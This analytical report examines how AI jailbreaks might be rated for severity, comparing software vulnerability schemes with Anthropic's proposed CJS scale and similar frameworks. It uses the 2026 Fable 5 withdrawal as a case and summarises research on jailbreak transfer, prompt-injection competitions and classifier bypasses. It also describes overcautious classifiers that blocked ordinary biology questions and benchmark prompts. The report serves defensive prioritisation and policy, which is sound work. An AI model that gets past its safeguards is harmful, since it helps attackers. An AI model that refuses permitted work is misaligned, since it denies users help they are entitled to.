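Current ratings mostly measure how much a jailbreak would help an attacker. CJS (Cyber Jailbreak Severity), the scale Anthropic proposed in 2026, also gives points for public availability. It has no axis for observed use and doesn't estimate how likely future use is.

### Scoring a jailbreak with CVSS

CVSS, a severity scale for software vulnerabilities, fits jailbreaks badly because it measures damage to the secrecy, accuracy or availability of data and services. Someone who jailbreaks a model usually damages none of these. Any harm comes later, often to people who have never used the model.

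Suppose someone with an ordinary account gets a model to write exploit code. The attack works over the internet, under normal conditions and without any action by another user. An analyst using CVSS version 3.1 could arrive at any of these base scores:

| What the analyst counts as damage | Base score |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the provider's system still works normally | 0 |
| A limited loss of accuracy, because the model gave an answer it should have refused | 4.3 |
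| Full control of other people's systems, which an attacker could break into with the code | 9.9 |

CVSS counts the direct consequences of an attack, so the reading that gives a score of 0 is probably the most faithful. It is also useless, since nearly every jailbreak would get the same score. Under the second reading, a jailbreak that produces malware and one that produces a rude poem would both score 4.3. Under the third, the score depends on what the analyst imagines an attacker doing next.

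Researchers have tried direct transfer on a larger scale by having language models rate 56 attacks on language models under four schemes: CVSS, SSVC, DREAD (a threat-rating method from Microsoft) and the OWASP Risk Rating (from a software security nonprofit). The ratings varied little across attacks, which suggests that these schemes can't separate serious attacks from minor ones. But language models may give similar ratings to any attacks they know only from short descriptions, so some of the similarity could come from the raters. Finding out would require human experts to score the same attacks.

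Part of SSVC, the decision tree that CISA recommends, is easier to apply to jailbreaks. An analyst can use its question about exploitation almost unchanged, but would need to replace its question about partial or total control of a system.

### The Fable 5 shutdown

The lack of an agreed rating mattered in June 2026, when the US government and Anthropic disagreed about one jailbreak. On June 9, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that the government hadn't objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

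Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and on Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about their report. It is unclear who asked for the tests, but a Politico source cited in IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* suggested that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

The export controls arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. They barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. According to IBTimes UK, a source familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to do so.

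In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had described its evidence only verbally. Anthropic understood the jailbreak technique to be little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that if all providers had to withdraw models over narrow jailbreaks, new model releases would essentially stop.

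The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Between those dates, Anthropic trained the new classifier described in the first section. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both were extraordinarily strong. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* notes that CAISI reviewed them before the controls ended.

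Nobody reported any malicious use of the jailbreak. Anthropic wrote in its June 12 statement that no jailbreak disclosed to it had led to a harmful result, and in its September report that it had found no malicious cyber activity on Fable 5. This is better evidence than a provider usually has, because Anthropic required customers to let it keep Fable 5 data for 30 days, so it could review conversations that it would not have kept for some customers of its other models. But Anthropic was checking its own product, and it could have missed misuse that was split into harmless-looking pieces.

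None of the three signals was present when the government acted. The technique wasn't public, nobody had reported an attack, and nobody had published an estimate of how likely one was. A software team using SSVC would have given exploitation the lowest rating.

The decision could still have been right. If a jailbreak let anyone break into thousands of important systems, a government would be foolish to wait for the first attack. The decision depended on how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do.

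### How serious was the Amazon finding?

Anthropic says the technique added nothing. The company ran the tasks in Amazon's report on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic names, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller and older models, could write the same demonstration exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only routine defensive work within its safety margin of probably innocent requests.

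Sources who spoke to Axios described the finding very differently, saying that Amazon had reached parts of Mythos that pose a threat to national security. Both descriptions could refer to the same results. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, so anyone who gets past those safeguards has in a sense reached part of Mythos, even if a weaker model could have given them the same help.

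The comparison with other models is the best public evidence on this point, and it favors Anthropic. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and CAISI reportedly reviewed the safeguards rather than the comparison. The testers also knew what they were looking for. A model that finds a flaw when someone points it at the right code might not find it in a large codebase that nobody has examined. Anthropic's post doesn't make clear how much help the other models got.

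Anthropic's own accounts also differ. Its June 12 statement mentions only that a few minor, already known vulnerabilities were identified. The June 30 post adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating an exploit. The document that introduces CJS lists exploit development as high-risk dual use, meaning work that security professionals do every day but that could do a lot of harm. Anthropic expects Fable 5 to block such requests, and separately states that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. By those categories, at least one of Amazon's results was more than a minor breach of the safety margin, even if a weaker model could have produced it.

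Anthropic's conduct is also disputed. *Fable 5 is back* (2026), a blog post about the episode, cites a Tom's Hardware report whose headline repeats a claim by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the controls. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with senior officials that Amazon had found a narrow bypass, not a full jailbreak. A company might well decline to treat a finding it considers trivial as an emergency, and an official who considers the finding serious could see that as a refusal.

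A later outside test supports Anthropic's claim that its safeguards are strong. The nonprofit FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that an attacker could get past the safeguards on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300, but that those on Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held. FAR.AI published these results four weeks after Fable 5 returned with its new classifier, so they are weaker evidence about the earlier safeguards that Amazon got past.

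### The four axes of CJS

Anthropic's proposed scale would make this kind of argument more precise. An assessor scores each finding on four axes. The first two cover what the jailbreak gives an attacker, and the last two cover how soon it could become a real-world problem.

| Axis | What gives a low score | What gives a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same; no gain at all scores 0 | Output at the level of an expert, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused; this scores 4, the maximum |
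| Breadth of capability gain | The technique works on only one vulnerability, which scores 0 | The same technique works for many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | A single prompt works, or the first or second try succeeds |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential; this scores 0 | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be; this gets full marks |

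Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows a lot about cyberattacks, while ease of weaponization depends on how much someone has to know about prompting language models. A jailbreak that takes a specialist weeks of prompting but produces an exploit no human expert could write would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

The quality of the output affects capability gain too. Suppose a jailbroken model reports 100 vulnerabilities, but only three are real. An expert could test all 100 and find the three, but a novice probably couldn't. Anthropic lowers the score in such cases because the attacker still has to supply the judgment the model was supposed to replace.

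CJS covers only a narrow range of cyber misuse. Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover fraud and scams that involve no hacking, or getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions. CJS would therefore have been of little use for rating most of the misuse in the previous section, such as the propaganda campaigns, the fake dating profiles, the rocket guidance software and the work on bird flu.

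### From four scores to a level

The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total to one of five levels: CJS-0 (None or Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) and CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

Adding points makes sense on a scale of this kind because the harm from a jailbreak is roughly the damage per use multiplied by how often people use it. If each extra point on an axis multiplies the danger by some factor, then adding points has the same effect as multiplying the dangers, just as adding decibels multiplies the intensity of a sound.

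This also explains why scoring stops at CJS-0 if a jailbreak has no capability gain, regardless of the other axes. Multiplying by a zero score would make the total zero, but adding one doesn't. Without this rule, a jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new would still score points for being widely shared and working on the first try. A zero on any other axis doesn't stop the scoring, which is reasonable because a confidential jailbreak can leak and a jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability can still do damage.

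Some easy jailbreaks may get severity ratings that are too high. A technique that consists of one simple prompt is easy both to find and to use, so its simplicity raises two scores.

The sum sets a floor. An assessor can raise the final level if the calculation seems to underestimate the danger, but can't lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- The model has produced something alarming in its own right, such as a critical and hard-to-find vulnerability in widely used software.
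- The provider can't fix the problem soon, because the jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model.
- The jailbreak becomes much more dangerous in combination with other findings that the provider hasn't fixed yet.

Evidence about exploits can only lower a CVSS score, whereas a CJS level can start low because a jailbreak is confidential, and later evidence can raise it. The floor stops a provider from arguing down a high rating, but the provider still chooses the four scores that produce it.

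Like CVSS version 4.0, CJS combines severity with likelihood in one number. Assume that all four axes run from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, and compare two findings:

| Axis | Finding A | Finding B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 1 |
| Breadth | 3 | 2 |
| Ease of weaponization | 2 | 2 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 9 | 9 |

A is a powerful jailbreak that only its reporter knows about, while B is a weak one that anyone can look up. They start at the same level but call for different responses. The provider should work on A quickly and quietly, because a leak would be serious. For B, it should check whether people are already using the jailbreak and whether the small gain justifies a stricter classifier. If providers published the four scores along with the level, readers could see the difference, just as a CVSS vector shows what went into a score.

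### Log4Shell at two dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with three hypothetical jailbreaks, each of which gets a model to find the Log4Shell flaw. Two are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model can find it. These jailbreaks give attackers something valuable, so they get serious ratings. The third is set in the present, when the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it. Its capability gain is zero, so scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

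The model does the same thing each time. The level falls because capability gain measures what the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, and they can now find Log4Shell without it.

Log4Shell can still be dangerous. A US federal agency that found it on a server today would have three days to fix it under CISA's rules, while a jailbreak that revealed the same flaw would get the lowest CJS level. The two ratings don't conflict, because CISA's deadline reflects the danger of leaving the flaw unpatched and the CJS level reflects how much the jailbreak adds to that danger.

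Anthropic decides which requests to block in a similar way. It wants Fable 5's classifiers to block "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, which means finding flaws that other widely available models would have trouble finding. Once other models can easily find a type of flaw, Anthropic would rather let defenders use Fable 5 to find and fix it. Helping someone find the same flaw could therefore stop counting as a breach of the safeguards from one month to the next.

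A CJS level therefore needs a date, and someone has to reassess old findings. Discoverability scores also go out of date, since a jailbreak that a trusted reporter is keeping private scores 0 on that axis but gets the maximum score the day someone posts it on a forum. CVSS puts facts that change over time in a separate group of metrics, so users know which ones to update. In CJS, such facts affect at least two of the four axes, and the total doesn't show which of them are out of date.

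The moving baseline makes sense for a provider deciding where to spend its time, because blocking help that attackers can get elsewhere for free protects hardly anyone and inconveniences defenders. The reasoning is weaker when the alternative is another model with weak safeguards. FAR.AI's test found two leading models that an attacker could jailbreak for less than $300. If the help available from those models counts as an existing tool, then a jailbreak of a third model that gives the same help has little capability gain. Each provider could truthfully say that its own jailbreaks add nothing because the other models give the same help, even though attackers could get that help from all of them.

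A government cares about the total danger, so it might want a second measure, which CJS doesn't provide, of what attackers can do with the easiest model available. It is also unclear whether CJS counts a model as an existing tool if attackers have to jailbreak it first. Anthropic's comparison for the Amazon finding doesn't depend on the answer, because the company found that other public models could discover the vulnerabilities without a bypass. If Anthropic's tests were fair, the Amazon finding would probably have been rated CJS-0 or close to it.

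### Which of the three signals does CJS use?

**Public availability.** Public availability is the only one of the three signals in the CJS formula. A published jailbreak gets the maximum Discoverability score, but so does an unpublished one that is very easy to find. Someone who sees only the score can't tell whether the jailbreak is already public or the assessor merely thinks people would come across it.

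A jailbreak can also qualify for both ends of the axis. It scores 0 if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, but gets full marks if it is easy enough to find. Amazon's technique may be an example. Only a few people knew that it worked, but if it amounted to asking for some code to be fixed, thousands of programmers could have found it by accident. An assessor would have to decide which condition matters more. Ease of discovery seems the better choice, since a reporter's silence offers little protection if anyone else can quickly find the same jailbreak.

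No axis measures whether a jailbreak has been used in real attacks. One that criminals use every day gets the same initial level as an equally powerful, equally well-known one that nobody has used. Evidence of attacks might affect the scores indirectly, for instance by showing that a jailbreak is easier to turn into an attack than the assessor thought. An assessor could also raise the final level because of attacks. Anthropic's three example reasons for adjusting the level don't include attacks, but it writes that there may be other reasons.

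Anthropic did mention observed use in the post that announced the plan for a scale. It promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe class of jailbreaks immediately after confirming their severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is using "to actively cause a devastating impact" on critical power grids or banking systems.

Anthropic gives some consideration to observed use, but its example describes a catastrophe already under way, in which banks have stopped working. CISA, by contrast, can list a software flaw after one failed attack. Evidence of attacks is most useful well before a catastrophe, when a few people have started using a jailbreak and the provider still has time to block it. The June post gives no rule for that stage.

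CJS doesn't estimate the probability of an attack. Three of its axes could help predict attacks, because attackers presumably prefer jailbreaks that are powerful, easy to use and easy to find. EPSS uses similar facts to predict attacks on software flaws, but its developers checked its predictions against recorded attacks. Nobody has published a comparable test of whether attackers use jailbreaks with high CJS levels more often than other jailbreaks.

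Leaving out observed use is defensible for a scale that assessors apply to new reports. When a researcher submits a jailbreak in confidence, there are usually no attacks to record yet, and providers have trouble detecting attacks anyway. CVSS base scores also leave out observed use. But CJS already includes likelihood, because it rates discoverability. An assessor who raises a rating because people could easily find a jailbreak should have at least as much reason to raise it because criminals have found it. Counting observed use would also help avoid the mistake Resilient Cyber warned about, of starting from severity alone.

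### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

Anthropic presented CJS as an early draft and had already begun working on a shared framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as similar in style to CVSS. The system grades jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how wide their scope is and how easy they are to deploy.

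These criteria closely match the first three axes of CJS, so the industry group appears to have kept the company's basic approach. None of the three measures whether attackers are using a jailbreak. Ease of deployment, like ease of weaponization, only indirectly indicates how likely attacks are.

The Forum's backing could matter more than the exact formula. Software teams can compare CVSS scores because vendors and governments use the same scale, while a scale that only Anthropic used would do little to help a government compare jailbreaks of different providers' models. The Forum had six member companies in June 2026, according to its executive director's statement to a US House subcommittee, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), but membership doesn't show that a company will use the new system to rate jailbreaks of its own models.

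### JEF and AIVSS

0DIN, a bug bounty program that Mozilla started for AI models, developed the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF) to compare jailbreak techniques across models and subjects. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* explains that a technique is more severe if it has a larger "blast radius", meaning that it works on more models and on models from more vendors. JEF also considers retargetability, or how easily someone can adapt the technique to a different purpose. This resembles breadth in CJS, but CJS considers only offensive cyber tasks.

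JEF and CJS can give different ratings to a jailbreak that works on every model. Under JEF, getting past ten models is much worse than getting past one. Jailbreaking the tenth model may add little under CJS if the other nine give the same help. Counting models makes sense for an organization that collects jailbreaks affecting many vendors, since one report can lead to ten fixes. The CJS approach is more useful to a single provider deciding what to fix on its own model. But if every provider relied on CJS alone, a jailbreak that affected all of them could get a low rating from each.

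The number of models a jailbreak works on might also help predict malicious use, because an attacker can keep using the technique on other models after one provider blocks it. However, 0DIN treats this number as part of severity, and a jailbreak that works on ten models may still have no malicious users.

OWASP, the nonprofit behind the Risk Rating, also has a broader project called the *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System* (AIVSS), which adapts software scoring to AI systems in general. It includes detailed rubrics and adjustments for an organization's environment. The project considers CVSS insufficient partly because attackers can change a model's behavior with carefully written inputs, and partly because nobody can fully see or predict how a model reasons. These are good reasons to change what a score measures, but it is still necessary to know whether anyone is carrying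 out the attack.

The table compares the main schemes by the three signals.

| Scheme | Public availability | Observed use | Predicted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 | Yes, in an optional metric | Yes, in the same metric | No |
| KEV catalog | No | Yes, required for listing | No |
| EPSS | Yes, as an input | Yes, in training data and through KEV listings | Yes, as a probability for the next 30 days |
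| SSVC | Yes | Yes, as a separate answer | No |
| CJS | Yes, combined with ease of discovery | No axis, though an assessor may raise the level | No |
| Anthropic's June response plan | No | Yes, in its example of a devastating attack | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Not among the criteria Ferreira names | Not among the criteria Ferreira names | Not among the criteria Ferreira names |
| JEF | Not covered by blast radius or retargetability | Not covered by blast radius or retargetability | Not covered by blast radius or retargetability |

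All four software schemes use observed exploitation in some way. Among the jailbreak schemes, it appears only in Anthropic's example of a devastating attack and as a possible reason for an assessor to raise a CJS level.

### Who decides the rating?

At present, the company whose model has the problem is usually also the one that applies the severity scale. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by Gleave and other contributors, criticizes this arrangement. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many leading developers before release and has personal contacts at others. Even so, the developers dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timetables for fixing them and don't guarantee to act on any particular report. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks.

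With a public rubric such as CJS, an outside researcher who thought a rating was too low could point to the axis the provider had scored wrongly. Capability gain would still be hard to contest, because scoring it requires comparing the jailbroken model with the best available alternatives, and the result depends on which alternatives the provider chooses and how hard its testers try.

In its June dispute with Anthropic, the government also treated a finding as more serious than the provider did. If both sides had used CJS, they could have narrowed the dispute to whether other models could do the same work, which an independent laboratory could have tested in days. CJS wouldn't have settled how quickly Anthropic had to fix the jailbreak or whether the government should withdraw the model in the meantime, because it has no counterpart to the deadlines CISA sets for fixing software flaws.

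## Where does the comparison with software break down?

The comparison is weakest for jailbreaks that could help cause a catastrophe, because evidence that someone has used one may come too late. Much of the comparison still holds for ordinary jailbreaks. Providers have more trouble than software teams identifying what they have seen and fixing it completely, but they still have to decide what to fix first.

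### One flaw, endless wordings

A CVE identifier refers to one flaw in stated versions of a product, so CISA and the EPSS developers can combine reports about it from many organizations. A jailbreak can't be defined this precisely because people can reword it endlessly, and it may work on several companies' models but fail on the next version of the same model. A provider that counts every wording separately will conclude that nearly all its jailbreaks are new and rare, while counting all role-playing prompts as one jailbreak will give it thousands of recorded uses but won't show it what to fix.

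The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) tried to treat jailbreaks like software flaws in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). It used its standard advisory format for two jailbreaks that worked with almost the same wording on many companies' services. One affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the other affected seven of those eight. CERT/CC considered each jailbreak low in severity on its own but thought their wide reach increased the risk of an attack. The advisory has its own number instead of a CVE identifier and lists services without model versions.

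The record is also incomplete. The advisory's status list marks six of the seven companies it covers as "Unknown". It lists the seventh, DeepSeek, as "Not Affected" by one of the jailbreaks, although the main text names DeepSeek among the affected services. DeepSeek had replied that it considered the report a traditional jailbreak, not a vulnerability in its architecture. With a software flaw, the two sides could have checked which versions contained the faulty code.

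A record of a jailbreak on one model is useful for another only if the jailbreak transfers, meaning it works on both. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested this on nearly identical models. They used 25 sets of training data, with three models trained separately on each, and made two versions of each model by giving it the same safety training with the examples in a different order. They then tried the same 3,212 jailbreak prompts on all 150 versions.

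Two models trained separately on the same data had the same most effective attack template, out of 91, in only 27% of pairs. When the two models differed only in the order of the safety examples, the figure was 67%. A provider that trains a new model from scratch may therefore need to rank jailbreaks again, even if the data hasn't changed.

But powerful jailbreaks transferred well. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that broke each model most often and found that they broke separately trained models only about 7% less often. The ranking changed much more than the set of dangerous prompts did. The largest of these models had 1 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to commercial models, which are far bigger and often have separate classifiers.

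*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on commercial models from a competition in prompt injection, a close relative of jailbreaking. In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The organizers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked 44 to 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

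They also found a group of 63 attacks that shared one template and differed only slightly in wording. Together, these attacks worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. This is good evidence that technique families exist and that software can sometimes recognize them by their wording. The transfer rates may be too high, however, because participants could take an attack that worked on one model and adapt it for others.

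*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports similar results from an earlier competition with 22 models and 1.8 million attempts. Attacks that worked on robust models tended to work on weaker ones, and models from the same company tended to share weaknesses.

Transfer is also partly predictable. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested 33 jailbreak strategies on 20 open-weight models. A jailbreak was more likely to transfer if it worked reliably on the original model and if the two models represented ordinary text in similar ways. In *JailBound* (2026), prompts developed on one open-weight model transferred best to several other open models and worst to Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems, with Google's Gemini models in between. The experiment couldn't show whether better training or extra safeguards caused these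 differences.

A defender of the comparison could argue that a jailbreak is more like an exploit than a vulnerability, and that exploits vary too. Attackers rewrite exploit code to avoid detection, but every version that uses the same flaw gets the same CVE identifier. A software team can tell which exploits belong together because one patch stops them all. A provider could likewise group jailbreaks that stop working after the same fix. The groups would be imprecise, because a new classifier usually blocks some versions of a jailbreak and misses others.

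0DIN, the bug bounty program for AI models, avoids the problem by keeping every jailbreak that has worked and testing them all on each new model. 0DIN put its count for Fable 5 at 11 while the model was offline in June 2026. That number is 0DIN's own claim, and the method tests only whether the stored wordings still work. Someone could reword a jailbreak that has stopped working and get past the safeguards again.

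A technique family, recorded with the models it works on and the date of the last test, can therefore serve some of the purposes of a CVE identifier. But any count of how often attackers use the family depends on how someone defines it.

### Fixes that only lower the odds

A software patch usually removes a flaw, so a team that installs it can consider the flaw fixed, but a safeguard update usually only makes a jailbreak less likely to work, and attackers can try again. If a technique still worked on 1% of attempts after an update, and the attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

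Real jailbreak attempts aren't independent of each other. A classifier that has blocked a prompt once will probably block it again, and the provider may ban the account before the hundredth try. A successful attempt may also produce little of use. Anthropic expects that when Amazon's technique gets past the June update, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Even so, the provider has to keep monitoring how often the jailbreak succeeds, rather than marking it as fixed.

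*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of how well a provider could block a jailbreak after seeing it in use. The researchers tested six known jailbreak strategies on three models, including GPT-4o, each with a classifier that screened incoming prompts. The defender saw one successful example of each strategy. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variations on each example, and the researchers trained the classifier on these along with harmless prompts.

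With this method, new attacks that used the same strategies succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. The researchers had also prepared altered versions of each strategy that the defender hadn't seen, for example by switching to a different code for disguising text. These succeeded less than 1/15 as often. Across both kinds of attack, the generated variations lowered the average success rate from 12% to about 1.3%. The retrained classifier blocked slightly more harmless prompts than the original one.

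These results support using observed attacks as a signal, because they suggest that one observed case can help a provider block much of a technique family. But the researchers wrote the altered attacks in advance, so nobody was studying the new classifier to find a way around it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who knew the method might be able to find one.

People's preferred jailbreaks may also change faster than a provider can retrain. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used votes on a public jailbreak site to simulate which jailbreaks people might choose each day, and different ones dominated the simulation at different times. Votes only roughly indicate which jailbreaks people use, and are an even weaker indicator of which ones they use maliciously.

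Newer classifiers are harder to get past and block fewer legitimate requests. Anthropic's earlier system refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a replacement that flagged 0.05%. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system, and none found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

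That doesn't mean no such jailbreak exists. Participants in Anthropic's paid testing program had also failed to find one for an intermediate version, but experts outside the program found several using automated tools and a lot of effort. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) reported that one automated attack evaded Anthropic's deployed classifiers almost every time. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, although the expert effort it needed differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart.

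Blocking legitimate requests can be a serious drawback. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, so an older, weaker model answered them instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules over several weeks and cut these fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Students and doctors benefited most. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the older model, so professional biologists couldn't yet use Fable 5 for their research.

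The safeguards also hindered independent testers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organizations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

A software patch can also break the product it is meant to protect. Software teams sometimes use temporary measures instead, such as a firewall rule that blocks traffic resembling a known attack. A classifier update is more like a firewall rule than a patch, because both can miss disguised attacks and block harmless activity.

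Providers still need to prioritize jailbreak fixes, perhaps even more than software fixes, because each one can inconvenience users for as long as it is in place. CISA's requirement of a clear remedy is harder to apply to jailbreaks, because a deadline for fixing one would need to specify how low the success rate has to be and how many legitimate requests the provider may block to achieve that rate.

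### Who has to act?

CISA's KEV catalog is useful partly because thousands of organizations have to install patches themselves, and some must first wait for a fix to pass through several companies. *Aftershock* (2026) measured how long Linux fixes took to reach Android, which is built on Linux. The median was 21.5 days for Android's shared core, which still lacked 39% of the fixes after 30 days. The median for software releases on Google's Pixel phones was 181 days, but that figure covers only eight cases.

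A provider that hosts its own model can update the safeguards for everyone at once. It can also withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. Log4j, by contrast, was built into thousands of products, so nobody could have withdrawn it from all of them.

A public list of exploited jailbreaks would be less useful than the KEV catalog, because customers can't install a fix for a hosted model, and a detailed entry for a jailbreak that still works could help attackers more than anyone else. The evidence behind the list would still help the provider decide what its staff should work on first.

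Developers can update a hosted model centrally, but they still need time to develop the fix. The new Fable 5 classifier reached users 19 days after the export controls began, although Anthropic spent part of that time reviewing Amazon's report with the government. The biology update took several weeks. When a software vulnerability is added to KEV, a patch often already exists and the slow part is getting people to install it. For hosted models, the slow part is building a safeguard that works without blocking too much else, and a list can speed that up only by helping developers decide where to start.

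Something like the KEV catalog could still help when a jailbreak works on several companies' models, because each company has to fix its own models and one may have seen attacks that the others haven't. Each jailbreak in the CERT Coordination Center's advisory affected at least seven services, which shows the need for coordination. The catalog would serve a handful of providers instead of thousands of organizations, so the providers could share the details privately.

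Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't recall it or make them install better safeguards. Unpatched software poses a similar problem, but the owner of an unpatched server is usually the likely victim of an attack and so has a reason to install the patch. Someone who downloads a model to misuse it has no reason to make it safer, so a list or deadline would have no effect on that person.

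Companies that host open-weight models for other people could still respond to a warning by updating their classifiers. Evidence of misuse could also influence whether a developer releases the weights of its next model. Neither would stop attackers from misusing the copies they already have.

### Frequent use with little harm

A successful software attack usually gives the attacker data or control that the owner wanted to protect, but a successful jailbreak may give the attacker only what they could have found with a search engine. A jailbreak's importance depends on what it adds to the tools attackers already have, which CJS calls capability gain. A jailbreak used thousands of times may therefore do less harm than another used once.

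A jailbreak of Fable 5 that a researcher publicized in June 2026 may show how little the attention a jailbreak gets has to do with the harm it can do. Kovacs, an editor at the news site SecurityWeek, reports that Anthropic examined the researcher's examples and decided that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but its review shows what a provider would need to check before treating a popular jailbreak as urgent.

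Jailbreaks can also make a model less capable, for instance because it has to work out a disguised question before it can answer. This effect is much smaller in stronger models, so it gives little reason to worry less about frequent use of a jailbreak on them. Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models of different strengths, using five sets of science questions. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance when jailbroken, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when allowed to think for as long as possible. The questions were multiple-choice, so the results don't show how well a jailbroken model would help with a long and dangerous project. Still, a jailbreak with no record of harm on an old model could be much more useful to an attacker on a new one.

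How often attackers use a jailbreak on one model is also a poor guide to how much they want the capability it unlocks. In FAR.AI's tests for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between models, and the testers found no universal jailbreak of the two most resistant models for less than an estimated $14,000. If attackers can get what they need from a model that is cheaper to jailbreak, a provider with strong safeguards may see little use of a jailbreak even though the same kind of misuse is common elsewhere. If that provider blocks the jailbreak, some of its attackers will switch to other models.

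Attackers can also exploit a software flaw without causing much harm, so software teams consider severity as well as exploitation. AI providers can do the same, but they have to update their severity ratings more often. Although full control of a server is as damaging this year as it was last year, the extra capability a jailbreak provides shrinks as other tools catch up.

If two jailbreaks give attackers about the same help, the provider should still normally start with the one that more attackers are using.

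### When waiting is too dangerous

Observed use is evidence that an attack has already started. CISA can accept evidence that comes this late because most organizations that receive its warnings haven't been attacked yet and still have time to patch. That reasoning fails if the first successful attack could kill thousands of people. Blocking the jailbreak afterward would protect against a repeat, but most of the harm would already be done.

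Peng and colleagues expected their rapid response method to work best when each failure does little harm, and warned that it might not be enough when a single output could directly cause substantial harm. The provider may also see a jailbreak in time if an attacker needs a long series of exchanges, or if people try the jailbreak on trivial requests before using it for dangerous ones. The lab that tested its techniques on Claude before its main distillation campaign gave Anthropic this kind of warning, but an attacker who needs only a few answers might not.

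Ranking jailbreaks by likelihood of exploitation can give a different order than ranking them by severity. Suppose a provider has time to fix one of two jailbreaks this month and measures all harm in dollars. The expected harm from each jailbreak is the expected number of malicious uses multiplied by the harm each use adds.

| | Common minor jailbreak | Rare severe jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Expected malicious uses this month | 2,000 | 0.0001 (a 1 in 10,000 chance of one use) |
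| Added harm per use | $500 | $5 billion |
| Expected harm this month | $1 million | $500,000 |

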